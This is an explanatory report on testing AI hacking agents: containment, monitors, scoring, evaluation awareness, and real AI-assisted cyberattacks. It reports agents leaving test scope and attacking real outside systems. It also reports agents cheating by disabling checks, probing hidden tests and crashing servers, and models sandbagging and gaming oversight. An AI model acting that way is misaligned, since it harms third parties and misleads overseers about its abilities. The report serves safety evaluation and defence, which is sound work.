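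The activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving the system. AISI then stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had already gone on for three days.

### What evaluators changed

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute made with support from the National Cyber Security Centre: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a reassessment of how the institute designs tests.

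The institute had already decided to make testers justify internet access each time rather than grant it by default. It also set out to build detailed network controls into its ranges, which could, for example, let an agent read one product's documentation while blocking every other site. Someone still has to check that such controls work. In July, AISI's engineers used AI models to search their own research platform for misconfigurations, and in March the institute released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of their containers.

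In live monitoring, a person or program watches a run and can block actions outside its scope. OpenAI replayed some of the Hugging Face runs through Codex's Auto-review and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But a monitor must also allow legitimate hacking. If it wrongly flags one action in 1,000, about 63% of 1,000-action runs will have at least one false alarm. It is therefore better to block only the flagged action and let the run continue, unless the agent has clearly left the test.

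Test design matters because agents seem more likely to look for a way out when they can't do the assigned task. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks OpenAI was using, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

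In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Faulty prompts don't explain every violation, since some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed. Testers also can't apply the check to searches for zero-days, because nobody knows in advance whether a usable flaw exists, so those searches need the strongest containment.

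Clearer instructions also help. In AISI's later simulation, one sentence ruling out unlisted targets greatly reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outsiders. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that agents compromised outside infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the scaffold and instructions from its products. But instructions alone aren't enough, because even a rate that low can produce an incident over many runs.

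It is safer to assume that any one barrier will eventually fail. Suppose an agent gets past a single barrier in one run out of 100,000. Over 141,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 76%. A second, independent barrier that stops 99% of those escapes reduces that chance to about 1.4%. The calculation doesn't hold if both barriers depend on the same service, or if one agent can tell the others how it got through. OpenAI's new design uses several independent controls and assumes that an agent may take over any one machine or service.

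Agents also need to be contained during training, because that is when the problem at OpenAI began. Some agents that probed their surroundings finished their tasks and earned a reward, which made further probing more likely. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says more generally that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

### What containment costs

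Testing an agent without internet access can make it look less capable than it is, because it has to rely on memory when it meets an unfamiliar product, whereas an attacker could look up the manual. The effect varies by agent. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy without going online, but internet access might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed.

Testers can recover some of the lost realism by supplying manuals and software packages inside the test. OpenAI's package service did this, but it could also connect to the outside. A frozen copy with no connection of its own is much safer, because an agent that breaks into it still can't reach the outside from there. But the agent can't get a tool that nobody thought to include. Testers should log every request for a missing package, so that they can tell whether the agent failed because it lacked the skill or the package.

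An agent may also infer from an artificial environment that it is being tested. In April, AISI placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. An agent that knows it is being tested may behave differently, which makes its results harder to interpret.

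The opposite mistake, treating a real system as simulated, is more dangerous for outsiders. Sol attacked a real website because it made this mistake, and its instructions supported the belief that the site was simulated. Testers should confirm that an agent is offline before telling it so, and they should give fictional targets names that no real site can have.

Stopping the tests also has a drawback. AISI's pause lasted about two months, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that time. On balance, the riskiest tests should still run in closed environments, even if some scores come out too low. Testers can report that a score may be too low and allow for that when judging the danger, but they can't undo a break-in at another company. CSIS likewise argues that safe tests should not reproduce real systems perfectly, and that evaluators should disclose the resulting limits.

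### What a test report should state

Siddik proposes that evaluators define a test's scope, list and check every route out, keep the logs, and decide in advance who can pause it and who will notify outsiders. Together with the failures of 2026, this suggests what readers should expect to find in a report:

| The report should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The permitted targets, and what the agent was told about everything else | Distinguishes a broken rule from a missing one |
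| Every tool, password and network connection available, including shared services | OpenAI's agents escaped through a service meant to keep them offline |
| Who checked the isolation before the first run, and how | In two sets of cases, the prompt described an offline environment that was in fact online |
| Which safeguards were off and which monitors were on | Shows how far the test differed from the product customers use |
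| Whether anyone has solved each task by the intended route | Impossible tasks make escape attempts more likely |
| Who could stop a run, and how long an alarm took to reach them | At AISI, three days passed before the first alarm |
| Every action outside the permitted scope, and how the testers looked for such actions | Organisations affected by Anthropic's models hadn't noticed |

Evaluators should also record the software version and configuration used for each run, who approved it and what changed afterwards. SC Media argues that customers need this record because a supplier may discover months later that an environment was faulty, and must then be able to say which tests the fault affected.

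A report that an agent stayed inside its sandbox is incomplete unless it also says what the agent could access from there. AISI's agents never broke out of their sandbox, but they didn't need to break out to reach the internet because the connection was already open.

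## Getting a score that reflects what the agent can do

A well-contained test can still give a misleading score, because the result depends partly on the testers' choices. They decide which scaffold the agent gets, how long it may run, how many attempts count and how to treat runs in which it cheated. METR (2026) could put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours from the same set of runs, depending only on how it counted cheating. The agent can also distort the result if it recognises that it is being tested or does badly on purpose.

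### Finding a scaffold that suits the model

Elicitation is the work of getting an agent's best performance by means of tools, prompts, scaffold and computing budget. Without it, a tester may mistake a poor set-up for a lack of ability. In early 2025, for example, METR's basic scaffold worked well for most leading models but not for DeepSeek-V3. The more elaborate one that helped, called Triframe, repeats four steps:

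1. The model writes a plan.
2. It proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it.
3. It rates each of the six commands twice, on a scale from −2 to 2.
4. The scaffold runs the command with the highest average rating.

The commands that ignore the plan give the model an alternative when the plan is bad. This probably helped DeepSeek-V3, which sometimes repeated a failing action many times. For a set of AI research tasks, METR used another scaffold, AIDE, instead of Triframe because AIDE had done better in the first runs.

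If testers adjust a scaffold until the agent does well on certain tasks, the scaffold may work well only on those tasks. METR therefore developed its scaffold on one set of tasks and took the final score from 83 others.

Models are also hard to compare because a scaffold that suits one may handicap another. To compare how dangerous they are, testers should give each model the best scaffold they can find and put similar effort into each search. METR admits that it spent less time on DeepSeek-V3 than on other models and didn't use the developer's tool-calling format, so its comparison may have underrated the model.

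### Token budgets

METR stopped each DeepSeek-V3 run on its general tasks after 2 million tokens or ten hours. The AI Security Institute later allowed up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. Budgets this different can change which model looks better. On METR's research tasks, DeepSeek-V3 given 16 hours did about as well as OpenAI's o1 given one hour. METR split the 16 hours into half-hour runs and kept the best result.

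A fixed token budget also favours models that need fewer tokens. On SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks than Sol with about a quarter as many output tokens. A tight limit would have widened the gap between their scores without changing what either model could do with enough tokens.

The most informative reports show how the success rate changes with the token budget, as OpenAI does for ExploitGym. If the rate is still rising when the tokens run out, the agent would probably do better with more tokens. If the rate levelled off long before then, the agent probably needs something else, such as another tool or a better idea.

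### Refusals

Most capability tests run with the developer's safeguards off, but the model may still refuse. Refusals can greatly affect the score, as in an OpenAI biology test with 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge and an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. Those figures are consistent with 38 correct answers, 16 refusals (including cautious answers that left something out) and 6 mistakes.

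| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 38 / 60 | 63% |
| Leave them out | 38 / 44 | 86% |
| Count them as successes | 54 / 60 | 90% |

Astra scores well below the experts on the first calculation and above them on the other two. OpenAI uses the third as a cautious upper limit. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested the same model, leaves refusals out, and so assumes that the model would do equally well on the questions it refused. That may not be true if those questions are harder.

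Testers can avoid refusals by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. But this version isn't always stronger. In a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model scored 0.35. In a test on how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only model scored slightly higher, 0.45 against 0.42. A cautious assessor should use the higher of the two scores.

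### Why evaluators call a result a floor

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what Astra can do, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or another scaffold might bring out more. METR makes the same point about DeepSeek-V3, noting that nobody can prove an elicitation technique can't be improved. Repeated failures therefore don't rule out a capability that a single genuine success would prove.

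A score is a floor on what the agent can do only if its successes are genuine. An agent that found the answers on the internet may do worse on a new target than it did on the test. A floor measured in a simulation also does not apply to real companies, for the reasons given in the caveats about Zero Energy.

### Average success and success in at least one attempt

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 5% of runs. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 independent runs is

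1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Both percentages describe the same agent, so a report that gives only one can make the agent look very weak or very strong. According to OpenAI, Astra averaged 59% success on Irregular's ten longer scenarios and solved nine of them at least once, while Sol averaged 27% and solved six. Astra's score is therefore 2.2 times Sol's when measured by average success, but only 1.5 times Sol's when measured by scenarios solved at least once.

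If an attacker can retry cheaply and without alerting anyone, the agent should be scored on whether at least one attempt succeeds. For example, a criminal who wants an exploit for a popular program can run the agent 50 times on a private copy and use whichever exploit works. Retrying helps only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked, which is easy with an exploit but much harder with, say, a forged document.

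When testing for accidents, the average result matters, because someone who gives an agent an ordinary job gets the result of one run, not the best of 50. If the agent deletes something important in 5% of jobs, a company that gives it 50 jobs should expect two or three deletions. A tester who kept only each agent's best attempt would hide nearly all of them.

The 92% also assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. An average of 5% could instead mean that it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, in which case 50 attempts per task would leave its score at 5%. Testers therefore need to run each task several times. If they run it n times and see c successes, they can estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

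1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the chance that k runs picked at random from the n include at least one success. With 3 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Putting the observed 30% into the simpler formula gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. With so few runs, the simpler formula tends to underestimate this chance.

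Keeping the best attempt can also reward luck. METR left one research task out of its DeepSeek-V3 test because models often did well on it by happening to pick good numbers. With enough attempts, a model could score well on that task without understanding the problem.

### How much a few runs can show

Long tests are expensive, so testers often run them only about ten times. An exact 95% interval shows how uncertain the result is. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end is the success rate that would give an agent a 2.5% chance of three or more successes, and the upper end is the rate that would give it a 2.5% chance of three or fewer.

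| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones) | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (a newer version on the same range) | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 86 of 226 (GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber) | 38% | 32% to 45% |

For 12 of 12, the lower end is the rate p at which p¹² = 0.025, which is about 74%. (The figure of 78% given earlier for this result allowed a 5% chance instead of 2.5%.)

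Ten runs each are too few to tell the two versions of Mythos Preview apart. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That may be affordable. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 42 runs of one version would cost about $7,000 in computing, though each run would take most of a day.

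These intervals account only for chance. An unsuitable scaffold or a scoring mistake can change a result much more, and repeating the test won't reveal either problem.

### Agents that cheat

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government standards agency NIST, used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports the results and defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. One form is "solution contamination", in which the agent gets information that gives away the answer. Another is "grader gaming", in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended.

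| Test | What agents did | Share of runs that passed by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag tasks) | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up or installed a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (known flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

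These rates are all low, but their effect on a score depends on how often the agent succeeds honestly. If an agent solved 5% of tasks honestly and passed another 4.8% by cheating, almost half of its passes would be false. If it solved 80% honestly, the same amount of cheating would make only about 6% of its passes false. False passes therefore distort scores most on the hardest tests, where an assessor is looking for the first signs of a dangerous ability.

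Cheating is a particular problem with agents because, as NIST points out, being able to run code gives them many unintended ways to solve a task. It is also easy to miss. If an agent cheats in 0.3% of runs, someone who reads 50 runs chosen at random has only a 14% chance of seeing at least one case. CAISI recommends using AI tools to help people search the records of runs, since reading them all can take too long.

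Whether an action counts as cheating depends on the rules. Looking up a manual is a normal part of the job, since a real attacker can use the internet too, but a walkthrough exists only for puzzles that somebody has already solved. Hamin and Edelman suggest stating the rules in the prompt and agreeing on which tools agents may use in each benchmark. Otherwise, two laboratories can run what appears to be the same test and get scores that aren't comparable.

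### One model, three time horizons

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol used its trial submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR then calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
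|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs as failures is probably too harsh, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks without a shortcut. Counting them as successes treats a fault in the test as proof of skill. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

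METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. That judgment is reasonable, but it rests mostly on evidence from outside METR's own test.

The best remedy is to close the loophole, state the rule clearly and run the task again. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the new runs may include less cheating. Until then, testers should publish the result under each scoring rule. They should also keep the cheated runs, because these show that the agent can find weaknesses in a system and will use them without permission.

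### Faulty tasks

Some scores are wrong even though the agent did nothing improper. OpenAI stopped using OPQA, one of its tests of research ability, partly because a review found tasks that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. If 20% of the tasks in a test are impossible, an agent that scores 72% has solved 90% of the tasks that can be solved.

If an agent passes an impossible task, either it cheated or the grader is broken. Testers can include a few such tasks to catch both problems, but not in a hacking test with weak containment, because impossible tasks seem to make agents look for ways out of the test environment.

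Small clues can also give away an answer. In an OpenAI biology test, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. A setting in the test environment had a name containing "single_true", and some early versions of the model inferred from this that exactly one candidate was correct. OpenAI has since retired the test.

METR discarded DeepSeek-V3 runs that ended in a server error. This is fair if the testers' equipment failed, but an agent can also crash a server through its own mistakes, and discarding those runs makes the agent look more capable than it is.

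Testers are more likely to notice faults that produce surprising results. If they check every unexpected success and ignore the failures, they will lower the score by removing false passes while leaving false failures. Checking a random sample of both successes and failures gives a fairer correction.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers usually measure it by searching the model's chain of thought for remarks such as that the task seems artificial. In OpenAI's replay of real Codex jobs, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. It also appeared in the records of 0.76% of the original jobs, so models sometimes suspect a test when the work is real.

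Apollo Research found much higher rates in its simulated tests of deception and sabotage. Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of runs at its second-highest reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at its highest. The difference between Apollo's rates and OpenAI's suggests that awareness depends heavily on how artificial the task looks, so a rate measured in one test can't be assumed to hold in another.

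GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card for the newer model, as quoted by thezvi.

None of these figures include cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model, which Anthropic released in September 2025, openly showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time. Anthropic's researchers tried to detect unspoken awareness by looking inside the model. They found representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", which had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these representations, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

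This is stronger evidence than a count of remarks, because the researchers changed the model and observed the effect. It suggests that recognising the tests accounted for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but not all of it, since the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models when the representations were suppressed. Suppressing them may also have disturbed other things, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

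OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" when a model acts on its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, in a way that makes the result misleading. Reasoning about the test without acting on it doesn't count. OpenAI uses another model to check the chain of thought for oversight gaming, but acknowledges that this method can't prove what caused the behaviour. In the honeypot test, Astra's reasoning about grading was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol's also covered how the honeypot had been set up.

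### What awareness does to a clean record

Suppose testers see no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs, but the model recognised half of them as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 500 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The highest plausible failure rate, by the 3/n rule for clean runs, therefore rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. If the model recognised 95% of the runs as tests, only 50 are informative and the highest plausible rate is about 6%.

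One partial check is to compare only the runs in which the model gave no sign of knowing it was being tested. In OpenAI's Codex replay, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall and about 57% fewer in those runs. So the improvement doesn't seem to depend on Astra saying it was being tested, although unspoken awareness could have contributed.

Apollo was more cautious about its own tests. It had only three days, and Astra recognised the tests so often that Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour little evidence of whether the model was aligned. This applies even to Astra's 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, which would otherwise look like a precise measurement.

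METR even argues that a cleaner record could be more worrying. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and would presumably notice worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved far less, METR might suspect that it had learned to avoid detection.

This argument risks treating every result as bad news. A clean record should count for something, since a well-behaved model would also produce one. METR argues that assessors can't tell good behaviour from successful evasion from the record alone. They also need evidence about how the developer trained the model and how the model behaves in real use. METR says getting this evidence requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally have before a release.

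Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that treats everything in the environment as fake may take risks it would otherwise avoid. OpenAI therefore handles results from runs with a lot of reasoning about grading much like results from a contaminated test, whether the model behaved well or badly.

### Doing badly on purpose

A model might deliberately score below its ability (sandbag) to avoid restrictions that a high score would bring. Sandbagging is hard to observe directly because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one, so researchers usually test whether a model is able to do it. They tell the model to do badly and compare the result with its normal score.

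OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, and both models' scores dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. Sol's results on an internal programming test didn't fall when it was told to do badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without its monitors noticing, though this finding comes largely from tests in which researchers had told it to evade the monitors.

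These experiments show that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so on its own initiative. Even so, they make low scores less trustworthy. Once testers have ruled out cheating and leaked answers, it is hard for an agent to score high without the ability being tested. But a low score could come from a lack of skill, a poor scaffold, refusals or sandbagging. To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to rule out every explanation except a lack of skill.

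thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra may already be sandbagging. Its results on some of OpenAI's biology tests were slightly worse than its predecessor's, while Sequitur Research, an outside organisation, found large improvements. He suggests that the model sensed it was in a test and was less inclined to do well. This is his own interpretation, not a finding in the system card. OpenAI had also changed the model's refusals for high-risk requests, which could lower a score without any intention to mislead, and different tests of the same subject often disagree.

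To investigate a case like this, assessors could count the refusals separately and run the same questions on a helpful-only version to see whether the low scores persist. They could also train a copy of the model on similar tasks, rewarding it for correct answers. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably already had the knowledge. Another warning sign is an agent that fails easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, although Irregular's results show that testers can be wrong about which tasks are easy for a model.

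## From test scores to the risk of real attacks

Even a reliable score measures only what an agent can do under test conditions. The harm an agent does in practice also depends on who can use it, whether they want to attack anyone, what they could do without it, how defenders respond and how much damage each successful attack does. An agent that thousands of criminals can use may do more harm than a much more capable one that can beat any cyber range but is available only to a few vetted researchers. In autumn 2026, attackers used a freely available AI tool against hundreds of organisations, and mostly relied on methods that security teams already knew.

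### Multiplying the factors

The expected yearly damage from one kind of attack is the product of six factors. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | What a capability test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to attack | 2,000 | 6,000 | Little, because this depends on access and on how much skill the user needs |
| Share of them who do | 5% | 5% | Nothing |
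| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 20 | Something, if testers record time and cost |
| Chance that an attempt works if nobody responds | 10% | 20% | A lot, if the targets resemble real ones |
| Chance that defenders fail to stop it | 50% | 25% | Little, unless the test includes defenders |
| Cost of each success | $200,000 | $200,000 | Nothing |
| **Expected damage** | **$10 million** | **$60 million** | |

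Uplift is how much more people achieve with an AI system than with the tools otherwise available. Here it is $50 million a year in extra damage. The agent doubles the chance that an attempt works, which a good capability test could detect. But three times as many people can also attack, and each of them tries twice as often. Together these changes would raise the damage twelvefold, but defenders also stop a larger share of the attempts, so it rises sixfold.

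The same calculation also gives an estimate of how much damage safeguards prevent. If restricted access kept the number of capable attackers at 2,000, the damage with AI would be $20 million instead of $60 million. The agent's score would be the same in both cases, so a threshold based on capability alone can't reflect this reduction in damage.

In reality the factors affect one another. An attacker who makes more attempts gives defenders more chances to notice the attacks, and beginners may choose smaller targets, which would lower the average cost. The "without AI" column also differs between attackers. An agent may only speed up the work of a state agency that can already break into most of its targets, but it may let a beginner break into systems for the first time.

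### What AI adds to a person's skill

The direct way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI system, leave others with ordinary tools, and compare how they do on the same tasks. Few published experiments of this kind seem to test hacking. Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied defence. Of their 58 participants, 34 tried to recognise phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and 24 tried to detect intrusions. With AI, people raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. This is some evidence that AI helps non-experts defend a network, but it doesn't show whether a beginner with an agent could break into one.

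The AI Security Institute's test on Zero Energy did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, as Help Net Security notes. Testers could copy the design of a biology study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which compares four groups: experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and AI models on their own. The novices could use several models together, as real users can. In a hacking version, the difference between the two novice groups would be the uplift, and comparing the assisted novices with the experts would show how much they still fell short. Comparing them with the models alone would show whether the novices contributed anything. A novice might even make a capable agent less effective by interrupting it or sending it after the wrong target.

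Such studies need a lot of people. If 30% of unassisted novices complete a task and AI raises this to 50%, researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total would be more than three times the number Tariq and colleagues had. If each person works for several days, the study is expensive, and newer models may be out before anyone has analysed the results.

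### Turning benchmark scores into damage estimates

Without such experiments, researchers can ask experts to estimate uplift. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built a model around this idea at SaferAI, a research organisation. It uses four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The method works as follows:

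1. The researchers chose nine kinds of attack, including ransomware (locking a victim's files and demanding payment) and the disruption of infrastructure.
2. They estimated the annual damage from each with little or no use of AI, based on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps with the help of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
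3. They took scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what an AI system can do.
4. Experts estimated how each factor would change at a given score, and how uncertain they were. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts, so that they could cover all nine kinds, and one human expert checked the models' answers for implausible values.
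5. A computer repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and combined them. The results form a distribution of possible annual damage.

Uncertainty grows quickly when several rough estimates are multiplied. Suppose an expert thinks AI doubles each of the four factors, with a 90% range from no change to a fourfold increase. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the best estimate is that damage rises 16-fold, with a 90% range from 4-fold to 64-fold.

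According to the model, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. A system that could reliably complete every task in both benchmarks would increase it much further. No single factor accounted for most of the rise, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other three have no upper limit. But capability tests also provide the least information about those three, so better hacking benchmarks would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

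The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human experts and were more confident. The human experts estimated the uplift for only one kind of attack, so it's hard to tell which group was closer to the truth on the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they argue that the figures are useful because critics can identify which estimate they reject, which is harder with a verdict such as "moderate risk".

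Another weakness is that the risk model's link between scores and damage is fixed. The method assigns the same risk to two AI systems that saturate both benchmarks, even if one is far more capable. It also doesn't account for improvements by defenders since the experts made their estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that no single benchmark can show whether an AI model has crossed an intolerable level of risk. It proposes combining test results with other evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which evidence about one changes the estimated probability of the others.

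### What is known about real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the company, the group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't work.

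Anthropic could observe what its model was doing, which a victim usually can't. But its account depends on records it has not published, so outsiders can't check the percentage. It also measures the amount of work rather than its importance. If people did the tenth of the work that Claude couldn't do, the campaign would have failed without them.

The attacks of autumn 2026 involved ARTEX, a scaffold for penetration testing, in which companies pay someone to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it in July. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) explains that ARTEX works with almost any language model, including open-weight models and versions with their protections removed, so no single AI company can restrict its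 use or see all of it. The developer withdrew the code in October, but other people had already copied it.

Researchers at the security company Censys found about 1,500 installations of ARTEX on the internet, according to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*. About a tenth of them also ran other software that is common in attacks. These counts roughly indicate how many people have such a tool and how many might misuse it, but one attacker can run several installations, and a legitimate tester may use the same software.

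Microsoft found that both criminal and state-backed groups had adopted ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that in one case an agent went from searching for exposed credentials to taking data in five minutes. Microsoft also said that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques. One of the groups it named, Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies by December 2024, before ARTEX existed. ARTEX probably helps a group like that work faster more than it expands what the group can do.

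Another group, Storm-0940, shows how many attempts an automated attacker can make. It tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations. Over five days in October, it also made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts on 327 accounts, or about 460 per account. Microsoft said that most of the targeting failed but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations", according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. Microsoft didn't say how many, so outsiders can't calculate the success rate. Even a 1% rate would mean access to more than 20 organisations.

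Governments have confirmed less about the attacks on their own systems. The European Commission detected an intrusion on 22 October and later called it "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool. The Commission didn't name the tool (Help Net Security, 2026, *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*), but Politico reported that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, had identified it as ARTEX. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. Investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting the staff as a whole.

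Canada announced on 30 November that someone had breached an online system for export permits, apparently with AI-enabled tools. On the same day, the British prime minister said that AI had enabled an attack on the welfare and pensions department. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada did not link its case to the European or British ones, and had not said who was responsible or whether they had taken any information. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, writes that American newspapers have also reported the alleged use of ARTEX against the CIA and two other intelligence bodies.

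These statements are good evidence that attackers now use AI agents against governments. They don't establish which models the attackers used, how much people helped or whether the same attackers would have succeeded without AI. The Canadian government says that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities are well known, and that AI helps attackers find and use them more quickly. Of the factors in the table, this mainly raises the number of attempts and the chance that defenders respond too late.

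There is weaker evidence that AI has also increased the number of capable attackers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says ARTEX has let criminals with few resources carry out complex attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mostly use AI to speed up existing work and rarely attempt anything novel. Those reports cover only users the companies caught, so they omit attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. Happe and colleagues also mention JadePuffer, a July 2026 case they call the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model.

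### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

After the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. He based this on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He also advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. But he said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

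A more sceptical reading is that attackers succeed because of poor security, with or without AI. The NCSC's annual report partly supports this. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, who blames years of neglected maintenance and a failure to put basic protections in place.

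This is a good argument about what to fix, but it gives little reason to expect less damage. If thousands of companies have the same old weaknesses, an agent that finds them easily can do a lot of harm without new techniques. The report also covers a period that ended only a month or two after ARTEX appeared, so it can't show what the tool has changed.

Sceptics can also point out that most tests have no defenders. By default, ARTEX doesn't hide its activity, and its rapid bursts stand out in a network's records. The NCSC says such tools "trade stealth for speed", which makes them easier to detect, though it warns that future ones may be quieter. But a security team that takes an hour to investigate an alarm can't stop an agent that steals the data in five minutes, unless an automatic system blocks it first.

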